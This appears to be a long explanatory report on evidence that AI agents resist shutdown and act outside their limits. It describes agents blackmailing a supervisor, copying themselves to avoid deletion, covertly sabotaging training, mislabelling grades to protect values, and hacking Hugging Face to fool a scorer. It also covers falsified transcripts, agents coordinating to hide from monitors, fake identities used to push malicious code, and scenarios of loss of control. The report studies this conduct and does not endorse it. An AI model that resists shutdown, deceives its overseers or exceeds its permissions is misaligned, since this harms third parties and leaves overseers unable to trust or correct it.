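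Zhang and colleagues built a broader test of 142 scenarios in which a simulated person asks an agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept a shutdown or hand its work to a replacement. In one, an agent working as a research assistant discovers that stopping for a security update means permanent deletion. The agent, running on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, never called the shutdown tool and replied that it would continue in the background.

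Across 15 models, agents showed what the researchers call self-preservation in 26.4% of runs, from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This overstates how often agents resisted, because the definition includes arguing openly and handing the decision back to the person. In 70% of the self-preservation cases, or about 18% of all runs, the step the person needed did not happen. In 43% of the cases, the agent appeared to comply in conversation, but its tool calls showed that it never took the step it had promised or claimed to have taken.

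The reasons the agents gave varied with the scenario. When the researchers replaced the threat of deletion with a mere restriction, the share of runs in which agents blocked the outcome out of self-preservation fell from 24% to 12%. No other change made agents cite their own fate less often, though four others made them cite the task less often. Agents resisted most often, in 69% of runs, when someone asked them to give up access or computing power, which fits the prediction about resources.

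None of this proves that the models want to survive, because a model's stated reason may not be its real one. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) likewise notes that when a small model has to choose between "keep" and "stop", choosing "keep" doesn't demonstrate a self-preservation motive. The motive matters less than whether the agent stops for a person trying to stop it, but it matters more to developers, because clearer instructions should help with an agent that is protecting its task but might do little for one that is protecting itself.

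### Blackmail in 2025 and what training changed

The best-known test of this kind is now mainly of historical interest. In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic and outside researchers then tried similar scenarios on 16 models, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*. Models from every major developer they tested sometimes chose blackmail, corporate espionage or other harmful conduct.

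Zhang and colleagues report that in the study, called *Agentic Misalignment*, a threat of replacement was enough to produce harmful actions even when nothing threatened the model's goal. A conflict between the model's goal and the company's new direction was also enough to make models leak documents, they report. Rules against such behaviour reduced the blackmail but did not stop it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints Anthropic's statement at the time that it knew of no such cases in real use.

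*From 8B to Frontier* describes a 2026 rerun with 22 models from nine developers. OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to have largely fixed the problem in their latest models. Anthropic also reports substantial progress on the original blackmail scenario. If the improvement is genuine, training can instil enough restraint to make the fourth premise false, at least in situations like this one.

The models may instead have learned to recognise the test. Researchers call it *evaluation awareness* when a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test. Whatever led the model to either conclusion could also have affected its behaviour, so the gap does not measure the effect of recognition alone.

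*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites a cleaner experiment. Researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test, and its blackmail rate on the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. Some of the model's good conduct therefore depended on recognising the test. But 7% is still far below Claude Opus 4's rate when it took the situation to be real, so much of the improvement is probably genuine. The comparison is loose, since the models differ and the intervention may not have removed every trace of recognition.

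### When cheating in training spreads

Training can also make a model less willing to accept correction. In November 2025, Anthropic published an experiment on reward hacking. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real tasks they knew were exploitable, and it learned to cheat, as they expected.

Around the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. It cooperated with fictional criminals and reasoned about harmful goals while presenting itself as safe. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs. Ordinary safety training with chat-style questions made its conversational answers look fine, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

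One of the most effective remedies was to tell the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. One explanation is that a model trained to break rules in secret learns to act like the kind of character who does so, and that giving it permission prevents this.

The experiment shows that a fault in scoring can lead to something close to resistance, without any reasoning about survival. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers taught the model about the cheats and deliberately chose the weak tasks. It also gives developers another reason to fix tasks that reward cheating, such as those the Qwen Team found in its own training.

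### Four failures in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, Lynch and colleagues looked for new kinds of misconduct. They wrote workplace scenarios in which an agent could do real harm, and had an automated auditor play the people and simulate the tools. They read the transcripts themselves, then measured how often the behaviour recurred. The study covers both misuse, which they call harmful compliance, and misalignment.

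The table covers three of the scenarios and gives the number of runs, out of 20 per model, in which each behaviour occurred. An OpenAI model judged the runs.

| Model | Secretly sabotaged training | Openly intervened in training | Altered company records | Leaked confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
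| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 5 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 19 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 | 0 |

**Covert sabotage.** The first two columns come from a scenario about a fictional research team at an AI company. The team wants to train a model in a way that the agent believes would remove the model's ability to withdraw consent. The agent has objected, and the project lead has overruled it. In the main transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly arranged for the training run to have no real effect, then reported success. It disclosed this only when the lead asked specific questions, and admitted that it had hidden its actions "to avoid detection".

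Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 of them covertly. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, when it made an unauthorised backup, and the other ten models never did. Every model sometimes intervened openly, by pausing the run or changing files without permission and telling the team. Open intervention is still overreach, but the people in charge can see and reverse it.

The agent in this scenario is protecting another model, and its own survival is not at stake. Its moral objection outweighed its deference. Developers want models to have moral objections, so they can't fix this simply by training models to care about less.

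**Assisting fraud.** In another scenario, a fictional founder is closing a start-up and has paid himself $35,000 of its money. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent 11 investors notices with a payout figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, left the $35,000 out of a reply to a suspicious investor and disguised it in the accounts. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In another run it refused to send the notices, and in a third it warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues point out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules call for the agent to refuse to help the founder but take no action against him.

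**Motivated mislabelling.** Developers increasingly use models to grade the behaviour of other models. Researchers took 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to maintain a system for mass surveillance. The grading model only had to label whether Sonnet had followed the instruction, and the correct label was always "no".

When told that truthful labels would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. The rate fell to 16.7% when it was told instead that the wrong label would discourage refusals. The same change lowered Claude Opus 4.8's rate from 74.4% to 3.3%. Under the original prompt, models from four other developers gave the wrong label between 1% and 14% of the time. The comparison favours those models, however, because the researchers chose refusals that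 Claude models tend to consider morally important.

Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 6.7% under a stricter definition of following instructions, and to 4.4% under the looser definition when the model was explicitly allowed to decline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label 26.7% of the time when it had that option. These results are good evidence that a model will sometimes protect a value from being trained away, as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. The prompt never said which Claude model the labels would train, so the grading model was not necessarily protecting its own value, though some of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning referred to "training future versions of me".

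**Coaching a whistleblower.** In the last scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 works for a fictional team at Anthropic and finds evidence that the company has overstated a new model's safety. It raises the matter with the team and then with the company's leaders, who tell it to drop the subject. After the system blocks its email to outside auditors, Claude gives the evidence to a hesitant junior employee, explains what a person could do with it, and drafts a message that she posts to researchers at other companies. It also warns her several times that she could lose her job.

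The researchers had no reliable way to count this kind of coaching. They counted only runs in which the model itself tried to disclose confidential information outside the company, and found 9 among 260 runs across 13 models.

In another transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro had instructions to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. When the operator told it to wind up its work, it first copied its memory files to a public site, reasoning that "I can't risk being deleted". When the operator objected, it removed its public appeal and secretly made another copy. The argument predicts this behaviour, but this is a single transcript from a search for failures.

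### How much staged tests can show

The obvious criticism is that the scenarios are contrived. An employee would rarely learn about a planned shutdown and the supervisor's affair from the same set of emails. A contributor to the discussion *Apollo Research did not find any instances of egregious misalignment* complains that the most alarming failures often require odd set-ups, with corrupted goals or incentives, that don't represent typical use. Thorstad similarly objects that the shutdown experiments used one kind of task and posed no risk of significant harm.

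Lynch and colleagues accept much of this. They deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios mostly while testing a few models. They developed the sabotage scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini's high rate may partly reflect that choice. Another model's low rate may mean only that nobody found a version of the scenario that would lead it to commit sabotage. Twenty runs are also too few to rank the models. A model with no cases of sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as 16%.

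The rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave at work. They can show that a behaviour is possible and recurs under the same conditions, which is reason enough to guard against it. Fixed sets of scenarios give fairer comparisons. Zhang and colleagues have one, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built another, with 297 scenarios in which models work as research agents inside AI companies. Only some of this research would threaten the model's continued operation. The institute still advises caution, partly because the scenarios cover only some kinds of misbehaviour.

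This criticism applies less to the mislabelling experiment. It changed one sentence about the consequences and kept the transcript and the correct answer the same, so the change in labels must come from that sentence. Real grading prompts would rarely state the consequences so plainly, but Claude Mythos Preview still gave the wrong label 27.8% of the time when the prompt didn't mention them.

Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with because it could bias the results in either direction. A model may behave well because it suspects a test, as Claude apparently did in the blackmail scenario, or behave badly because it thinks it is playing a part in a story. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the sabotage scenario might be a test, which was more often than any other model. It covertly sabotaged the training in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. The rates are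 similar, but 20 runs are too few to show whether suspecting a test changed its behavior, and a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

Thorstad also objects to drawing conclusions about catastrophe from such tests. An agent that avoids shutdown to finish some maths problems might still stop if carrying on would kill people, and nobody has tested that. This is a fair objection to the strongest version of the argument, but a company that runs agents also needs them to stop when much less is at stake. Even under Palisade's strongest instruction, Grok 4 resisted in 2% of runs. At that rate, about 20 of every thousand agents told to stop would carry on.

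## Agents that acted outside their limits on real systems in 2026

In the summer of 2026, agents taking hacking tests attacked real companies and tried to deceive real people without being told to. The testers wanted to measure skill, not to provoke misconduct, which makes these cases harder to dismiss as contrived. The conditions were still unusual, because the testers had switched off protections that customers' agents normally have.

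### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest case began with ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that OpenAI used in July to measure how well its models could hack. Each task gives an agent a program with a known security flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions allowed no other method and warned that an agent would fail if it used one. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to see the most they could do.

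*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents did. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They explain that many tasks were impossible by mistake. ExploitGym's makers estimate that in 30% to 40% of the tasks, the specified flaw gives no way to reach the flag. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the tasks (22%). OpenAI's figure may be lower because it checked only the flag, so an agent could pass some impossible tasks by another route.

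The problem began two months earlier in training, when some tasks needed files that the agents had no way to reach. On 12 May one agent left a note on a shared internal service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began writing their own. By late May, agents had reached the internet without permission, and a team at OpenAI had seen some of this activity. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity took the service down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages. The leaders responsible for incidents did not understand what the messages meant.

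The main events after that were:

- **7 July.** OpenAI resumed testing with tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another.
- **8 July.** An agent with an impossible task found a new way to leave messages and asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.
- **10 July.** An agent found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had exposed on the internet, and shared them. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.
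- **11 July.** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds of others joined them.
- **12 July.** A large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators do not know why.
- **13 July.** Hugging Face locked out the agents that remained.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.
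- **19 July.** An alert led OpenAI to agents that were attacking its internal systems.
- **20 July.** OpenAI found evidence that its agents had also attacked Hugging Face, and told the company.
- **21 July.** OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly.

By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

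According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. They also took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In the separate attack on OpenAI, agents read 956 stored secrets, including keys to other systems. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

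### What the agents were trying to do

The investigators found that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They therefore hardly needed to steal the answers to the test, which early reports, such as one by Fortune (2026), had described as the aim of the attack. But the agents had read ExploitGym's published paper and believed that an automated scorer would examine their transcripts and fail any agent that had got its flag the wrong way. They hoped that records at Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

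Wijk and colleagues had a model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. By its labels, 97 agents wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The investigators had little time to check the labels. OpenAI's report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The labels suggest that many agents had both aims, but their interest in the scorer better explains why they kept going once they could produce the flags.

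The agents attacked another company because they guessed that OpenAI would check their transcripts when it marked the test. OpenAI was not checking transcripts, so the agents could have got full marks on 9 July by handing in the flags they had worked out.

The investigators used a model to examine between 10 and 30 transcripts and found strong evidence that agents often recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators saw no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task.

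Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined, although some may have done so only briefly. The investigators describe one agent that refused because it considered the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked on the board whether it could email a real researcher to request access to a dataset. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed this on the grounds that it would be social engineering.

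No agent warned a person. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone and didn't look for one.

The agents showed less concern for their own survival than instrumental convergence might suggest. The group often needed a member to try something that would probably end its run or ruin its score, and many volunteered. One went ahead after another agent approved the attempt on the condition that it accept "permadeath". Most volunteers seem to have given up less than this suggests, because they thought the scorer would fail them anyway. Bostrom's point about copies may apply, since a shared goal can survive the loss of one agent. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate.

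### Falsified transcripts

The agents also worked on making their transcripts look honest. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contain false parts, such as a command that the agent did not run. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. In the reasoning they read, the agents were always trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. The investigators could not rule out subtler falsification, which would be harder to detect.

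OpenAI, however, says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both accounts can be true only if those logs are different from the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators. The difference matters because companies rely on such records to catch misbehaviour.

The agents often worked around automated security checks at both companies but paid much less attention to deceiving people. The investigators found only rare and fairly weak reasoning about being detected by people. In one of the clearest examples, an agent wrote a harmless-sounding description for a harmful change to Hugging Face's code.

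### What training had rewarded

OpenAI traces much of this behaviour to training. When it reviewed the research model's training, it found that cheating had become more common over time and that some of it had earned rewards. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program that it could test but not read. The agent got access to the hidden original, copied it exactly and received the reward.

OpenAI also trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes they began doing the same through unapproved channels. The longer an agent could work on a task, the more likely it was to explore its surroundings and end up on the message board.

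OpenAI argues that its public products would have behaved better. In its own preliminary experiments, designed after the attack, the tendency to break into outside systems fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standard instructions and harness of a public product. These results are plausible, given that one added sentence stopped most of the resistance in Palisade's shutdown experiments. But if they hold, the model's restraint depends heavily on its instructions, which a customer or a researcher can change.

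### The limits of the investigation

OpenAI invited the outside investigators and set the terms of their work. They spent six days on site over three visits, instead of the two days originally planned. Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It also left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. They could not run experiments on the research model because OpenAI had locked it away.

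OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that some of their judgements in editing the report took account of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future.

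Many of the transcripts run to millions of tokens, too much for people to read in the time available, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. They made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators noticed no lies in the analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any.

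Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports criticism of these arrangements. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said that OpenAI's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal argued that groups like METR depend on AI companies for access and want to stay on good terms with them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI left the exact prompt out of its report.

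These are good reasons to distrust any conclusion about how often such things happen at OpenAI, but weaker reasons to doubt the account of the attack itself. The investigators disclosed that the transcripts they had on their first two visits covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. The final set covered a little over 90%, and they tested this by tracing a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them.

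### Fake identities in a British test

Two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking challenge on a simulated network 122 times with seven models, and agents took 19 such actions across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent, so they are not independent evidence.

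In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, another GitHub user warned that the code was malicious. The agent denied this, then replaced the code with a new harmful version, claiming that the problem had been an accident and was now fixed. The maintainer refused the change.

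The agent also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them or their coding tools to run the code. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

No agent tried to break out of the sandbox. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the misconduct began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no real harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

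A faulty prompt partly explains what happened, because in some runs it misled the agent into believing that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also acted outside their limits in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. Nobody had told them not to use the internet against real people, because AISI had not thought this necessary for models with safety training.

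According to AISI, the evidence is mixed on whether the agent thought it was deceiving real people. In its reasoning, it judged that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", iTnews reports, but it seems to have decided that the developers were part of the test. An agent that wrongly concludes it is in a test can hurt people while treating its actions as harmless.

### A message board on a German wiki

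Some of OpenAI's agents had already been using DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers that anyone can edit, to swap answers and tips. Willison dates the first posts to 24 May. A moderator noticed them on 2 June and began deleting pages, but the agents made about 13,000 more edits in the week from 16 June. When they detected that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names starting "ZZZ". The activity stopped on 22 June but resumed briefly in July.

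Reuters first reported the story in September, after researchers searching the internet for stray agents found more than 15,000 edits by agents on a public wiki. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names the agents had given themselves. The agents shared test answers and advice on hacking, cheating and hiding from human monitors.

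OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. The researchers had noticed that the edits stopped soon after people or organisations linked to OpenAI visited the site, and inferred that its staff had found the agents and shut them down. Nolan writes that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and said that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. If the researchers are right, some OpenAI staff saw in June that agents had improvised a message board on a public site, about two weeks before the Hugging Face attack began.

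Volunteers soon found more websites. Fortune (2026) reported 12, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes outside researchers still finding new ones. These agents were allowed to use the web, so they did not have to escape from anything.

### Anthropic's incidents and other disclosures

Anthropic disclosed during the summer that Claude had hacked three companies, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five cases from July and August in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta got out of a test environment and reached another organisation's systems.

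On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police, submitted a federal form despite instructions not to, and used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). None of these acts needed much hacking skill, and an agent can waste police time if it can fill in an online form.

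In late September, OpenAI revealed that its agents had accessed some data from US government websites (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*). In October it disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

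By November, companies that use agents but don't develop them were also worried. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reports that some banks were restricting their own agents to stop them from acting outside their limits. In a survey by the security company Salt Security, nearly half of security and technology professionals said that an agent had taken an unauthorised action in the past year, or that they suspected one had. This figure combines confirmed cases with suspicions, so it is a better measure of concern than of incidents.

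### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Journalists and companies have called nearly all of these agents "rogue". The table compares the three cases with the most public detail.

| Case | Task | Safeguards switched off | What the agents knew | Harm | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Break into programs through a specified flaw | Hacking filters, standard product instructions, automatic review | Often wrote that the attack was out of scope | Stolen credentials, private data and code | Hugging Face, then OpenAI a week later |
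| AISI test | Solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network | Hacking filters; internet left open on purpose | One judged GitHub real but seems to have taken its developers for part of the test | None found | GitHub users and AISI's security team |
| German wiki | Answer test questions | Unclear; the agents had web access | Shared advice on hiding from human monitors | More than 15,000 unwanted edits | A moderator in June, outside researchers in August |

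Critics object that the word is an anthropomorphism, suggesting a servant who turns on a master. It also draws attention away from the people who switched off the filters, set tasks that had no solution and let a test continue after an alert. A commentary on OODA Loop's *What Happened* emphasizes OpenAI's training, in which models had shared advice on hacking and cheating well before July and had then learned from the results. Constellation Research asked in a headline whether Anthropic's disclosure about the three companies was a real worry or marketing.

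Others think this excuses the agents' behaviour too easily. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column whose author discloses having a fiancé who works at Anthropic, complained after the Hugging Face attack that few people seemed ready to acknowledge its implications. A badly designed test explains why an agent might look for a way round it, but not why hundreds of agents joined an attack on another company when many could see that it was out of bounds, or why some tested ways to falsify their records.

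"Overreach" and "misalignment" describe the behavior of the agents at Hugging Face more accurately than "rogue", which fits poorly in one respect because the agents never gave up the job that OpenAI had set them. They were trying to pass its test, and nothing in the transcripts suggests a plan to seize power or to keep running for its own sake. "Misalignment" is accurate because the instructions said that other methods would fail, and the agents responded by looking for ways to deceive whatever enforced the rule. An agent that was merely too eager to please would have given up or reported the problem.

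The critics have a stronger case about the AISI test, where nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone and one agent may have thought the developers were fictional. But most people would know without being told that they shouldn't invent several identities to get malicious code past a stranger.

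## What loss of control means and how near it is

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face locked them out two days later. Whether the incident counts as a loss of control depends on how hard control must be to regain, and definitions differ on this.

### Competing definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reserves the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act has a broader definition, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces. It covers cases in which people can no longer reliably steer, change or switch off a model, even if they soon regain control.

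The Hugging Face attack is closer to the European definition than to the other one. For several days OpenAI was not effectively directing its agents, but there is little public evidence that it would have struggled to switch them off if its staff had understood what the agents were doing.

A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a still broader definition, which includes any AI system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its operators (quoted in Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues' 2025 report for the evaluation group Apollo Research). Read literally, this covers the agent that deleted PocketOS's bookings. Stix and colleagues worry that loose definitions will lead people to raise alarms over minor events and then ignore serious ones. The safety report's definition is the most useful of the three for judging danger because it excludes ordinary misbehaviour.

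### From a stopped agent to a permanent loss

Stix and colleagues sort loss-of-control scenarios by how much harm they do and how hard they are to interrupt. A "deviation" does some damage but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain. They reserve "strict" loss of control for events as severe and permanent as human extinction. The four cases below follow the same order, from easy to reverse to irreversible.

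**An agent that somebody stops quickly** is not out of control in the safety report's sense. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, ended all its runs within an hour of noticing unusual data leaving a test system. An agent can still do permanent harm without anyone losing control of it, since it can delete a database in seconds. The PocketOS agent was answering its user's questions again straight after it deleted one.

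METR uses the term **rogue deployment** for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For example, an agent with an employee's permissions might start a job on the company's cloud that keeps running copies of a model after the employee has gone home. The company owns the machines and can turn them off, but first it has to discover the job and trace everything the agents have started.

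The Hugging Face attack is a borderline case, because OpenAI's staff had launched the agents and only the agents' activities lacked permission. The Peak's *The tech world is getting nervous about AI safety* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as writing that public evidence is "totally consistent" with something worse, namely that agents set up persistent rogue deployments inside OpenAI after 12 July. His claim is true but weak, because the outside investigation stopped at 13 July and the evidence is therefore consistent with many other possibilities.

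To keep running outside the company that made it, an agent needs a copy of a model's weights, computers powerful enough to run it, and a way to pay for them. If it only rents access to a model through a company's service, that company can close the account. Stealing weights is harder than starting a cloud job. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two people have to approve access to the weights, according to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that treats AI as a leading global risk.

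Once copies are running on machines with many different owners, investigators have to find every one. If there are 100 copies and each has an independent 95% chance of being found, the probability of finding them all is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) therefore distinguishes containing the threat from neutralising it. Governments might contain such agents by cutting off data centres, networks or even electricity, but dormant copies could start up again when the power came back. Cutting off electricity would also endanger people who depend on medical equipment, which is the kind of harm that "extremely costly" refers to.

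**Lasting loss of human control over important decisions** is the case in the safety report's definition where control is impossible to regain. Gruetzemacher points out that it would not always mean extinction. People might live on in some comfort without being able to change how the world is run.

### Sudden loss and gradual handover

In most accounts of that last case, capable agents hide their aims and then act suddenly, before anyone can respond. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route that requires neither betrayal by the agents nor a jump in their abilities.

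Kulveit and colleagues begin with why economies and governments serve people at all. They think it is partly because people steer these systems to some extent, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but mostly because the systems can't function without people. Firms need workers, who then spend their wages, and states need taxpayers. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, consumer spending made up about 70% of the American economy, and labour's share of it had stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI does most of the work, less money goes to workers, and firms have less reason to make what workers want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

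Competition would push companies to hand more decisions to AI agents, even if nobody liked where it led and no single decision looked like giving up control. Suppose one shop lets an agent settle every refund immediately, while its rival has a clerk approve each one. Customers prefer the first shop, so the rival replaces its clerk with an agent. The same happens with choosing suppliers, hiring and lending, and after ten years neither shop employs anyone who knows how to do these jobs.

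Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may notice they are losing control and still fail to stop it with laws, because the losses reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the proceeds on influencing policy and public opinion. The researchers distinguish a relative loss, in which people stay rich but decide less and less, from an absolute loss, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

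The part about competition is convincing, and it is already visible on a small scale in how often experienced Claude Code users turn off approvals. The rest depends on AI replacing most human work, which is a long way off if nine in ten executives see no effect on employment at their own firms. It also requires that people somehow lose the power they have as shareholders and voters. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another assumption in such accounts, that AI keeps progressing while people lose influence. A collapse in consumer spending or a political backlash might cut off funding for AI research and stall the process halfway.

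Writers disagree on how to classify the passive ceding of control to AI systems. The safety report calls it "passive" loss and mostly sets it aside. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. Gruetzemacher classifies it as accidental loss, along with groups of agents that interact too fast for people to supervise. For such accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt a stock market, because no opponent will adapt to them, but it is hard to see how one would work for an economic shift that takes thirty years.

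Better alignment would not prevent a gradual handover. Every agent in the two shops did what its owner wanted.

### METR's three questions about rogue deployments

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the most thorough attempt so far to assess how near the second of the four cases is. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored agents. METR then assessed whether those agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment.

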